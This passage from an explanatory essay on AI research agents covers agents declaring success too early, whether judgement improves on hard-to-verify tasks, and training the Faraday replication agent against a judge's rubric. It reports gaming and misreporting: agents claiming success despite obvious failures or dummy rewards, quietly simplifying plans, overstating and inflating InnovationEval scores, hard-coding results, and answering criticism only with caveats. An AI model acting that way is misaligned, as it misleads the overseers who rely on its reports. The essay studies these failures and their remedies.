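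This result is weaker evidence of a missing ability than it may appear, because the verifier gave no credit for novelty and a human engineer asked to speed up a program would usually use known techniques too. Familiar methods were enough for the task, so the result doesn't show what agents would do if every familiar method failed. InnovationEval comes closer to testing that, and the agents did poorly on it.

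### Declaring success too early

Agents can also misjudge their own results when nobody has given them a score to aim for. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled successive stages of a machine-learning project, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the paper. The researchers tried to keep the scaffold minimal. Three of the four attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) doesn't work. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper.

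Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failures:

- The agents fell back on outdated software and common data formats from their training data, even when their instructions said otherwise.
- They replaced difficult plans with simpler ones.
- They lost track of earlier decisions and settings.
- They declared success despite obvious failures.
- They lacked specialist knowledge.
- They designed experiments with poor scientific taste, meaning a poor sense of which experiments are worth doing.

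One project was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a tree search. Training hit its computing limits after 1% of the planned steps, and the agent switched to a simpler standard method, which removed the idea the project was meant to test. In another project, an agent announced that it had validated its hypothesis and matched the baseline, but the error it measured was zero only because the program used a dummy reward signal.

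Changes to the scaffold reduced some failures. The team saved the settings in a file that every prompt referred to, kept a log of each session and had the agent test its code before running the experiments. These changes helped with memory, although the growing number of files became a problem. Written instructions were less effective against the agent's old habits. After an error, it often blamed the correct software library and went back to the version it remembered.

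The experiments used models from 2025, and four attempts are too few to establish how common each failure is. But the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 also overstated their results in InnovationEval, so the problem evidently persists in better models, at least when an agent has a reason to report progress.

### Improvement on less verifiable tasks

The most direct reply is that people mistake being worse at something for not improving at it. *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. METR's results give this some support. According to Newsroom America, METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago. It now rates the work of the latest models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". That bar is presumably lower than practical usefulness, since METR's staff found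 none of the designs useful.

Todd's clearest example is LMCA, Redwood Research's set of over a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. METR (2026) also used it to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. Experts score each argument, and the test compares a model's scores with theirs. If progress continues at its pace since 2023, models will match human experts on this test in the first half of 2028. But recognizing a good argument is easier than producing one, so an agent that matched the experts at scoring might still be unable to write arguments they would rate highly.

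Todd also cites a benchmark of research taste, in which models design experiments to reach a goal such as adapting a model to a particular task. A model with better taste reaches the same performance with less compute. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. But the benchmark can measure taste only because progress toward the goal can be scored numerically, so it doesn't test how well models choose which goals are worth pursuing.

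Todd treats verifiability as a matter of degree and says the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. An agent that gets feedback after a month instead of a minute has about 43,000 times fewer chances to learn from one result before trying again. Parallel runs can provide more results in the same month, but the agent can't use any of them to choose its next experiment until they arrive. Todd accepts that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other abilities, but expects skills learned on verifiable tasks to partly carry over.

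The evidence doesn't yet show how fast judgement is improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Owen and Bye reported poor results, but they think recent models did far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have.

### Training with a rubric

If a task has no automatic test, a judging model can score the work against a rubric, a written list of what good work should include. Falck and colleagues used this method to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that replicates published results. Replication is a step towards open-ended research because papers leave out many details, so the agent has to work out what the original researchers did.

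In each task, Faraday gets a paper with one figure of results removed and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to redo the experiment and draw the figure. The full experiment often won't fit within these limits, so the agent must decide how to shrink it while still testing the paper's claim. Faraday directs the work and can ask Codex, running GPT-5.5, to write the code.

The training reward works as follows:

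1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claim.
2. After each attempt, a judge based on GPT-5.5 has 10 minutes to inspect the code, the agent's actions and the original figure. It can rerun the code.
3. The judge scores how closely the new figure matches the original, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its budget, and whether it worked honestly.
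4. The system averages three judgements to reduce noise. The judge also assigns credit to individual turns, for use in reinforcement learning.

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and tested it on 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. A better prompt for GPT-5.5 narrowed the gap only slightly. Faraday also did better on average than Qwen3.6-27B without this training. Both used the same simple harness and could call Codex, so the difference came from training.

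Training on the judge's opinions could simply teach an agent to please the judge. To check for this, the team paid 20 researchers who had PhDs or were studying for them to rank attempts. They also preferred Faraday's work when the judge had rated it higher. Faraday was less likely to hard-code a result or take shortcuts that made its work look better, so this kind of training may reduce false claims of success.

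The experiment tests only part of what open-ended research requires. The tasks last an hour, a person has already chosen the question, and the judge has the original figure as a reference, which would not exist for a new research direction. The 100 papers were also well known, so the models may have remembered some of the results.

### Which failures point to training or scaffolds

Faraday is the strongest evidence here that training was missing, because the trained and untrained models had the same scaffold and coding tool. Poor responses to criticism also look like a training problem. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could see the objections and had enough money and time to address them, but still only added caveats. The reruns in InnovationEval also look like a training problem, because the models recognized that they were inflating their scores. A better memory would not have supplied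 anything they lacked. A scaffold could block some of this behaviour, but its designers would have to anticipate each form it took.

Ordinary software could easily prevent some other failures. A scaffold can reject a paper that is too long, require a review at fixed times and restart an agent that stops with most of its budget left. It can also store settings and repeat a promising experiment before accepting the result. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code were more consistent between runs in their makers' harnesses than in the shared one, though their best results hardly changed.

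Consistency could also come from training. In the same study, the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in their average scores but by only 0.122 in their best scores out of three. A scaffold that picked the best attempt would close part of the gap, as would training that made the better attempts more likely. Written lessons from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017, so whether a memory scaffold helps depends on the model.

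METR's test-design task and the lack of novel methods in Li and colleagues' study don't show which remedy is needed, because neither group compared a trained model with an untrained copy or tried several scaffolds designed to encourage better ideas. InnovationEval's 15% is just as ambiguous. Sol may have lacked the judgement to find a better technique, or a scaffold that kept several ideas under consideration might have led it to one. More computing time might also have helped, although the agents in the shadow evaluations left much of their budget unused.
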